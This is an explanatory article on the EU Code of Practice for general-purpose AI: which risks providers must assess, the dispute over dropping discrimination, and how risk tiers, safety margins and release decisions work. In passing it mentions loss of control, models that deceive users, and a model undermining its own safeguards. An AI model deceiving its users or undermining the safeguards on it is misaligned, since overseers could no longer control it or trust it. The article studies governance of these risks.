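# Risk categories and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

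## What the Code is and whom it covers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments through which AI companies can show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover every company with a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The third, Safety and Security, covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. Here, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless otherwise stated.

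Under the Code, a company must judge four risks separately: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of human control over the model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation of people. Each company, rather than a regulator, writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds each of the four risks acceptable and also the "overall systemic risk", a term the Code does not define. It is far from obvious that these judgments can be compared with one another or combined.

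### Which models the AI Act singles out

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different kinds of task, and developers can build it into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added a rough numerical test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

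Providers of most of these models have only light duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) of the Act defines. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. A harm that any small model could cause just as easily therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

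High-impact capabilities cannot be observed directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a provider knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

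Article 55 puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers;
- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

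The article gives providers little more guidance than that. It names no particular risk and sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Code names four risks and sets out a procedure for deciding whether each is acceptable, but it lets the provider decide how much risk to accept.

### What signing does for a provider

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging codes of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed this one with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The work ran past its original target of May 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nine of the experts led the Safety and Security chapter, with Matthias Samwald,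 Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, as the European Commission notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, the drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, write in the objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could in principle conclude that a company had kept every commitment and still fallen short of Article 55. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a provider stronger legal assurance, because compliance with it creates a legal presumption of conformity. Article 55 lets providers rely on codes of practice until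 such a standard exists.

In the meantime, the European Commission promises a Signatory (a provider that has signed) a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it would have if it proved compliance in some other way. A provider that does not sign must still demonstrate compliance "through other means", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties apply whether or not a provider signs, and they took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

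### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 Signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. In addition, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

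The list does not show which of the 21 companies signed the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission, that chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and many of the smaller companies are probably in that position. For the large developers, the chapter is the main point of signing, and xAI's is the only signature the Commission singles out as partial. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have therefore probably all signed it, though this is only an inference.

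The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group at about 26 on 1 August 2025. At least one company, Accexible, was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but no longer on it by September. The best-known companies from the first group all remain on it.

Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, declined to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. It was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either, although a company's absence may only mean that it never publicly addressed whether to sign.

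Signing the Code can also matter for models that Europeans cannot use. In April 2026 the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models that were not yet available in the EU. Landauro (2026), in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, quotes the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code includes assessing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Code partly supports this, since signatories promise to keep assessing risk throughout a model's life, including development. But the full assessment is required only before a model goes on the EU market, so it is less clear what a provider must do for a model that it never sells in Europe.

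### The assessment cycle

The full assessment has four steps, which Samwald and colleagues set out in Measure 1.2 of the Code:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose. The four specified risks go on the list automatically, and the provider has to look for others. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.
2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering outside information (past incidents, research, what rival models can do), testing the model, modelling how the harm would unfold, and estimating how probable and how severe it would be.
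3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote down beforehand.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and goes back to step 1.

Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice real help with making a pathogen, and that this fails the provider's own criteria. If the provider adds a filter to block such answers, it has to run the assessment again with the filter in place, and check among other things how easily a determined user could get round it. If that is still quite easy, the provider has to go through another round. It doesn't have to redo work that is still valid, so later rounds can be much shorter than the first.

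The process continues after release. Signatories also promise lighter tests at "trigger points" of their own choosing, such as a date or a given amount of training compute, and they monitor how the model behaves in use. The provider repeats the full cycle if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. A serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable could undermine that case.

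Providers record all this in two kinds of document. A provider sets out its general rules in a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) and applies them to a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report). The rules in the Framework include risk tiers, which are levels of risk that the provider defines mainly by what a model can do.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
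| Covers | The provider's models in general | One model, or several that make sense only together |
| Main contents | Acceptance criteria and risk tiers; the safeguards that each tier calls for; estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far; who is responsible for what | Why this model's risks are acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement; test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation; the safeguards in place |
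| First due | Two weeks before the model goes on the market, or four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission of it, whichever is earlier | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office sees good faith and has an interim report |
| Review | At least every 12 months | Whenever the justification weakens, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
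| What the AI Office sees | The full text | The full text, apart from any cuts that national security law requires |
| What the public sees | A summary, if assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires one | The same |

Outsiders therefore work mostly from summaries, and a provider may remove material from these to protect trade secrets or keep its safeguards effective. When a public document has no criterion for some risk, outsiders often cannot tell whether the full Framework also lacks one or the provider left it out of the summary.

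### What the providers have published

Of the three large developers whose documents are most useful here, only OpenAI explicitly ties its text to the Code. OpenAI (2026) calls its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, the "publicly available summary" of the company's Framework under the Code. The document covers all four specified risks and names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider responsible for compliance in the EU. It also serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI uses "systemic risk" in it for the risks covered by either the EU or the Californian law, so not every definition in it comes from EU law. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains in force as its own account of how it manages severe risks, which OpenAI says may go beyond what the law requires.

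Google has signed the Code, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest listed on the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July. Its process runs from risk identification to a "risk acceptance determination", which is the Code's phrase without the word "systemic". The company promises a review at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the document's adequacy has been "materially undermined", which is also almost exactly the Code's wording. Google DeepMind very likely wrote this version with the Code in mind, but it does not claim that the document satisfies the Code. As a Signatory, Google must give the AI Office a Framework, which may contain more than this document.

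Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements", but did not name the Code among these. The risks listed at the time were cyber offence, CBRN, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on the company's safety practices, also listed harmful manipulation, so the list matched the Code's four risks. This is decent evidence that Anthropic now uses the framework for the Code as well, though the page does not say so.

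The other document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the Frameworks the Code requires build upon this policy. It now describes the policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fourth revision in under five months. According to Anthropic's hub, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The company's tiers for cyber offence and harmful manipulation are in the compliance framework.

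## How the four risks were chosen

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires providers to assess CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation because Appendix 1.4 lists them as "specified systemic risks". Providers assess any other risk only if they screen it and conclude that it is systemic.

The drafters shortened the automatic list from six risks in November 2024 to four in the final version of July 2025. They merged one risk into another and removed large-scale discrimination. Much of the dispute about the list concerns that removal, so discrimination is a good example of how the screening treats an unlisted risk.

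### How a provider screens a risk

Samwald and colleagues divide the screening into three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It works from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It also has to take into account past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.
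2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each candidate.
3. It decides from that analysis which candidates are systemic risks.

Appendix 1.1 also gives about a dozen examples that Signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. They include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the AI Act's definition of the term: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale to the products that others build on the model.

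Six "contributing characteristics" also count towards a finding of systemic risk: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or can be caused by only a few people. The Code does not weight these characteristics or require a minimum number of them.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources of systemic risk. Some are capabilities, such as operating autonomously. Others are propensities (what a model tends to do), such as discriminatory bias. The rest concern the model's setting, such as its access to tools or its number of users.

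### Taking discrimination through the steps

If the provider of an advanced model screened large-scale discrimination as a possible systemic risk, it could hardly leave it out of step 1, because Appendix 1.1 gives non-discrimination as an example. In step 2, it would find several signs of systemic risk. The list of sources includes both discriminatory bias and the number of users. The harm also grows with reach, because a thousand employers who rely on the same biased model will tend to reject the same people.

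Step 3 then depends on the essential characteristics. Bias can clearly spread at scale, because products often inherit the bias of the model they are built on. The market condition is a little harder to establish, but bias seems to me to meet it, because the definition expressly treats harm to fundamental rights as one way of affecting the market, and biased hiring or lending changes who gets work and credit. A provider could argue that discrimination harms people's dignity more than it affects any market, but this seems to me a weak reading of the definition.

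A provider can more easily drop the risk of discrimination by concluding that it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since small and old models discriminate too. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disagrees. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. Other research on bias and model size is mixed. A provider could therefore defend either conclusion, and the Code leaves the initial decision to the provider.

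Once the provider rejects a candidate risk, most of the Code no longer applies to that risk. The provider doesn't have to write scenarios for it, test for it or set acceptance criteria, because those duties cover only "identified" systemic risks. The Model Report must describe how the provider screened risks of the five types, so the AI Office should be able to see roughly how the provider reached its decision. However, the Code doesn't explicitly require the provider to give reasons for each rejection.

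### What a place on the list changes

A provider cannot use the specificity argument, or any other, to screen out a listed risk. Even if its model is very poor at biology, the provider must still analyse the CBRN risk and decide whether it is acceptable, though this may not take long for a weak model. It must also define risk tiers for each of the four listed risks, whereas for other systemic risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

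The explanation for choosing these four risks is brief. Samwald and colleagues say the list follows from the five types of risk, the nature and sources of systemic risks, and the "international approaches" that drafters are to take into account under the AI Act. They don't show how each of the four meets the essential characteristics.

The reference to international approaches only partly explains the choice of the four risks. Recital 110 of the Act, which Appendix 1.4 cites, summarises the risks that such approaches have identified. These include CBRN, cyber offence and problems of control, but also harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, which are not among the four. There must have been some other reason for the selection, and the earlier drafts give a better idea of what it was.

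### From six risks to four

The table shows how the treatment of each risk changed. "Own entry" means every Signatory had to treat the risk as a separate systemic risk.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Cyber offence | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Loss of control | Own entry | Own entry, as "loss of human oversight" | Own entry | Own entry |
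| Automated AI research | Own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Own entry, with persuasion | Own entry, if large-scale and harmful | Own entry, as "harmful manipulation" | Own entry |
| Discrimination | Own entry, if large-scale and illegal | Own entry, now without intentional misuse | Include if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Screen |
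| Privacy | May include | Consider | Include if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Screen |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed the six risks but gave no criteria for choosing them. The drafters asked readers what the criteria should be, which risks to add first, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They received 354 responses to their survey on the draft.

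The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) cut the list to five risks and set out the considerations behind it. Some came from the legal definition, and others concerned the nature of the risk, such as its speed and reversibility. The remaining three were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. No other version comes as close to explaining the list. Discrimination was still on it, so the drafters evidently thought then that it fit well enough.

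The drafters gave no specific reason for merging automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They may have done so because automating research is a capability, and they wrote that they had clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They also limited the discrimination entry to cases that arise from a model's own tendencies, leaving out intentional misuse.

The second draft was less clear about unlisted risks. In one place Signatories committed to considering a further set of risks, including privacy infringements and abuse imagery, but in another the drafters only "invited" them to draw on it. In a note, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign.

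The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made the decisive change by removing discrimination from the list. The drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws. They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the original name clearer.

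They also dropped the practical considerations because these might change and might depend on the Signatory. They made tiers compulsory only for listed risks, after feedback that tiers might not suit the others.

The final text of July 2025 keeps the same four risks but has stronger rules for other risks. The March draft required a provider to add another risk if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text requires the provider to run the whole screening process. Samwald and colleagues also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, and any capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. These changes look like concessions to the critics, although the drafters' public statement on the final text does not explain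 them.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics objected to the list of risks well before discrimination was removed from it. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft neglected present risks to fundamental rights, for which there was evidence, in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". For cyber offence, at least, "theoretical" is no longer a good description, given the Commission's talks with Anthropic about its cybersecurity models. But CDT's point that there was already evidence of harm to rights does not depend on whether the safety risks became real.

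The third draft drew a much stronger reaction. Eight people who had helped negotiate the AI Act, including the Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they protested that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" and said "this was never the intention". They warned that providers might adopt more extreme political positions, facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation, or contribute to discrimination.

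It is harder to establish what companies wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports that one unnamed participant in a discussion wanted fewer requirements on AI companies, so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This general wish for lighter rules doesn't show that companies asked for a shorter list. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, worried in its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, that the effort spent on the listed categories would leave too little for risks with better recent evidence behind them. Industry pressure may well have helped to shorten the list, but I wouldn't treat that as established.

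#### Does the law require a risk to be specific to advanced models?

The drafters and the legislators read the AI Act differently. Benifei and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities matter for deciding which models the rules cover, but that the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. On this view, the drafters mistakenly used the test for which models are covered to decide which risks providers must assess.

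The wording of the Act mostly favours the drafters. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the condition does apply to risks. The letter quotes the later part of the definition, on health, safety and fundamental rights, but not this part. The legislators' better argument is based on the Commission's power to designate a model because of its reach. If a risk must always be specific to the most advanced capabilities, the provider of a widely used but less advanced model might have to assess systemic risks even though its model has none by definition, and it is hard to believe that the legislators intended this.

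Even if the drafters are right about the condition, "specific" could mean either that only the most advanced models pose the risk or that these models make it substantially worse. Only the second meaning fits the drafters' own list, because people can write phishing emails and propaganda with ordinary models. The Code deals with this by describing cyber offence and manipulation partly in terms of what a model adds, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. The drafters could have described discrimination in the same way, for instance as the extra harm when one highly capable model makes decisions for a large share of employers. Specificity is a reason to define discrimination more narrowly, but it doesn't obviously justify removing it.

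#### Do other laws cover the gap?

The drafters' other argument was that different laws deal better with these risks. CDT went through the laws in turn and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on AI systems apply to finished products, and the stricter ones only to certain uses. A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside them. Even in a high-risk product, the maker has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information, which may not include a bias in the underlying model.
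- The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, but whether a particular model falls under it can require a case-by-case assessment.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

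A general-purpose assistant might give worse career advice to people who write in a particular dialect. If its maker runs no large platform and nobody markets the assistant for a high-risk use, these laws may not require anyone to assess that risk in advance. Equality law could still give the victims a remedy, but only after they have been harmed.

In CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), written about the third draft, civil society groups argue that model providers would have to assess all systemic risks even if the other laws had no gaps, because the Act requires this regardless of anyone else's duties.

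The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that risks to rights depend on how developers pre-train and fine-tune a model, which downstream companies often cannot change.

The groups seem to be right about the law, because Article 55 has no exception for risks that other legislation covers. The drafters also applied their argument inconsistently. They kept manipulation on the list even though the AI Act already bans certain manipulative practices, and they referred to the European Commission's guidelines on that ban when they defined harmful manipulation in the Commission's third draft.

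#### How far the final text meets the criticism

The critics also overstated their case when they called assessing risks to rights "entirely voluntary". The March 2025 draft already required providers to include any such risks that were foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text goes further by requiring every Signatory to screen for risks to fundamental rights. The harmful manipulation category also covers some of these risks, including threats to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics.

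Still, a provider can screen for discrimination, find that it is not specific to advanced models, and consider it no further. The main check on this is the Code's rules on serious incidents. If a provider learns that its model led to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, it must report the breach within 15 days, whether or not it had identified the risk beforehand. It must also take such incidents into account the next time it compiles its list of candidate risks. A provider that drops discrimination may therefore have to reconsider it, but perhaps only after the model has harmed people.

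The drafters want the specificity condition to stay strict. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urge the Commission to declare, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This would make it easier for a provider to exclude discrimination from the risks it addresses, unless the Commission also accepted that a risk can be specific to advanced models because they make it worse.

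## How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

After identifying and analysing a risk, a provider must decide whether it is acceptable. Measure 4.1 sets out what the acceptance criteria must contain and requires the provider to allow for error when applying them. Measure 4.2 makes the decision to go ahead depend on the result.

### What the criteria must contain

Samwald and colleagues attach three conditions to the risk tiers for the four specified risks.

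The provider must define its tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures, but it can't substitute them for capabilities. If a provider wanted a tier for models that tend to deceive their users, for example, it would also have to describe how well such a model can deceive. A good practical reason for the rule is that testers can measure a capability before anyone outside the company has used the model. The drawback is that risk doesn't depend on capability alone. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous with a million anonymous users than with fifty vetted ones. The Code's glossary nevertheless says that each tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk", so the provider has to explain how the capabilities in a tier translate into that level of risk.

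The tiers must also be measurable, a word the Code doesn't define. Two versions of a template from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, show how a tier can be made easier to measure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for the third draft of the Code, has a cyber offence tier for models that can carry out attacks with the sophistication and scale typical of nation states. The version for the final Code, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), adds that a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can check this directly, whereas they could disagree about what is typical of a nation state. But METR concedes that some of its example tiers don't come with a way to measure them.

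Finally, the provider must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the model reaches the top tier, the provider therefore has to add a higher one, and so has to consider the next level of danger before the model gets there. The Code doesn't say how far above the model this tier may be, so a provider could set it too high to make any difference for years. Little would prevent this except the requirement that tiers be "appropriate" and the duty to justify them.

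Tiers are compulsory only for the four specified risks. If a provider concluded that discrimination was a systemic risk of its model but that tiers didn't suit that risk, it could instead set a limit on how differently the model may rate equally qualified applicants from different groups.

The provider must also describe how it will use the tiers. For example, it might require a filter and identity checks before release for any model that scores above a certain level in a hacking test. It must then justify how this use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. This duty is partly circular, because the Code doesn't define acceptable risk apart from the provider's own criteria.

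### What happens when a model reaches a tier

A model that reaches a tier may still be safe enough to release, because the risk that has to be acceptable is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Measure 1.1, point (2)(b), requires the Framework to describe, in general terms, the safeguards the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. This requirement would have little point if reaching a tier always ruled out release.

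The provider therefore has to measure both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, including against people who try to trick or retrain the model. To measure what the model can do, testers need a version with few or no safeguards, because a filter may hide an ability without removing it. The more a release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider has to test it. In the Model Report, the provider must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do, which should show how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

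Providers can blur the distinction between whether a model has reached a risk tier and whether its risk is acceptable. Because a tier may include a risk estimate as well as a capability, one company could say that its safeguards keep a model out of a tier, while another with the same model and safeguards could say that the model has reached the tier and is acceptable.

When deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, the provider must take into account everything it learned from its analysis, so staying below a tier is not enough by itself. For example, if criminals had already caused serious damage with a model that scored below the tier, the provider could hardly rely on the score.

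### The safety margin

When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk may change.** A model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because the provider gives it better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may fail to get the best performance out of the model, and the provider's earlier assessments may have turned out too low.
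- **The safeguards may fail.** Users may get round them or switch them off, and a model may undermine them itself.

The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code sets no minimum size and doesn't require a number. In the European Commission's published version of the March 2025 draft, providers were to use percentages or other quantities where possible, and otherwise to be cautious in another way, such as by setting milestones low. The drafters admitted that safety margins were "still a developing practice", and they left this guidance out of the final text.

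The margin can also depend on who did the testing. Providers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. A provider that searches early enough and still can't find anyone qualified may do without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a wider margin.

### Going ahead or not

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment cycle. It must also restrict the model, keep it off the market, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary. The same applies if the provider can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, though the Code doesn't define "soon".

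The rule covers training and internal use as well as sales. But a full assessment is required only before the model goes on the market, so a provider deciding whether to stop a training run might have only its lighter tests to rely on.

Some models are also much easier to recall than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back the copies people have made of a model whose parameters it has published. A decision to publish is therefore close to final, and the provider needs to be surer before making it.

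Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires a provider to estimate, for every risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. This forecast is meant to help the provider prepare. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers.

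The forecast is most useful when read alongside the list of safeguards. If a provider expects its model to reach the next tier in six months, but the security measures for that tier will take a year to build, it must speed up the security work or slow down the model's development. The March draft required the provider to check at each training milestone whether the model might, before the next milestone, reach a tier for which it lacked adequate safeguards. If so, the provider had to have them ready in time. The final text covers this under the more general rule about risks that will soon be unacceptable.

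### A worked example

Suppose a provider's cyber offence tier begins at a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 48%. (These numbers are invented.) The provider adds its safety margin to the model's score and checks whether the total reaches 60%.

The test measures what the model can do, so the margin at this stage covers abilities the test missed and later improvements. Outside testers got a score 6 points higher from the provider's previous model than its own staff had, so the provider allows 6 points for missed abilities. It also plans to give the new model better tools in a few months. One engineer expects these to add 4 points, for a total margin of 10, and another expects them to add 9, for a total of 15.

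With a margin of 10 points, the adjusted score is 58%, so the provider treats the tier as not reached and doesn't need that tier's safeguards. It must still find the risk acceptable under its rules for models below the tier, and find the other risks and the overall risk acceptable too. If it does, it can release the model.

The Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. An obvious one is that the new tools add 6 points or more, since the model would then score at least 54%, and the 6-point allowance for missed abilities would bring it to at least 60%. If the tools turn out to add 9 points, the model scores 57%, or 63% with the allowance, so it has reached the tier. Because the provider is making this change deliberately, it has to complete a new full assessment before it releases the improved version.

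With a margin of 15 points, the adjusted score is 63% from the start, and the provider treats the tier as reached. At this tier, its Framework requires a filter for harmful requests and identity checks for anyone who wants advanced help with hacking. Under the Framework, the residual risk is acceptable if skilled testers get past the filter in no more than 5% of attempts.

The testers succeed in 2% of attempts. The provider doubles this to 4% to account for the third kind of uncertainty, since attackers will probably find new tricks. As 4% is within the limit, the provider finds the risk acceptable. If the other risks are also acceptable, it can release the model with both safeguards.

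If the testers had succeeded in 3% of attempts, the doubled figure would have been 6%, and the model would have failed. The provider could then improve the filter and test again, offer the model only to vetted customers and reassess it on that basis, or withhold the model. If the provider had planned to publish the model's parameters, the filter would have been of little use, because people could run the model without it.

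If the 60% tier is the provider's highest, the provider may need to add another. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, but doesn't specify whether a tier counts as reached when the model reaches it only because the margin is included. A careful provider would add a higher tier anyway.

The provider may well release the same model in both cases, but the choice of margin determines whether the model comes with the extra safeguards. Here, that choice depends on a disagreement between two engineers about how much some new tools will help.

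### A shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones

Large providers release many models, some of which are smaller or cheaper versions of models they already sell. Appendix 2 reduces the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called the reference model.

A reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the model, and the Code assumes that it does for its own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

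The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the provider must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or new tools, that is likely to make the model materially more dangerous. If the provider is uncertain about the scores or the reference model, it has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

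Providers apply this test to one risk at a time. Suppose a provider improves a model's ability to program but leaves its knowledge of biology much as it was. The provider may be able to use the shortcut for CBRN but not for cyber offence. It would then have to arrange an independent evaluation for cyber offence and give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release, but it wouldn't have to do either for CBRN. It could skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report on this ground only if it met the test for every risk it had identified.

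The shortcut reduces the work of gathering evidence, but the provider must still decide whether each risk is acceptable and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. Measure 4.2 still applies during that time if the provider concludes that the newer model's own risks are unacceptable.

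The March draft had a narrower version of this. It covered only models that a provider had derived directly from a reference model, for instance by compressing or fine-tuning it, and the reference model had to have passed an assessment under the Code. The drafters wrote that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The final text drops both limits, so a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code. This probably matters little for the most advanced models of late 2026, which are well ahead of any early-2025 model, but it could matter for smaller ones.

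### From "unacceptable" tiers to tiers not yet reached

The basic idea of the acceptance test also changed between March and July 2025.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier required for each listed risk | At least one at which the risk is unacceptable, "particularly" without appropriate safeguards | At least one that the model has not reached |
| How providers may define tiers | By capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates, or a mix | By capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
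| What providers must justify | How they chose each tier and how it relates to a harmful outcome | The criteria, and how their use keeps the risks acceptable |
| Plans for stopping | The conditions under which the provider will not proceed, and the steps for withdrawing a model | No separate plan, but the provider may not proceed if the risks are unacceptable |
| If the risk is already acceptable | The provider considers whether to reduce it further | No such step |

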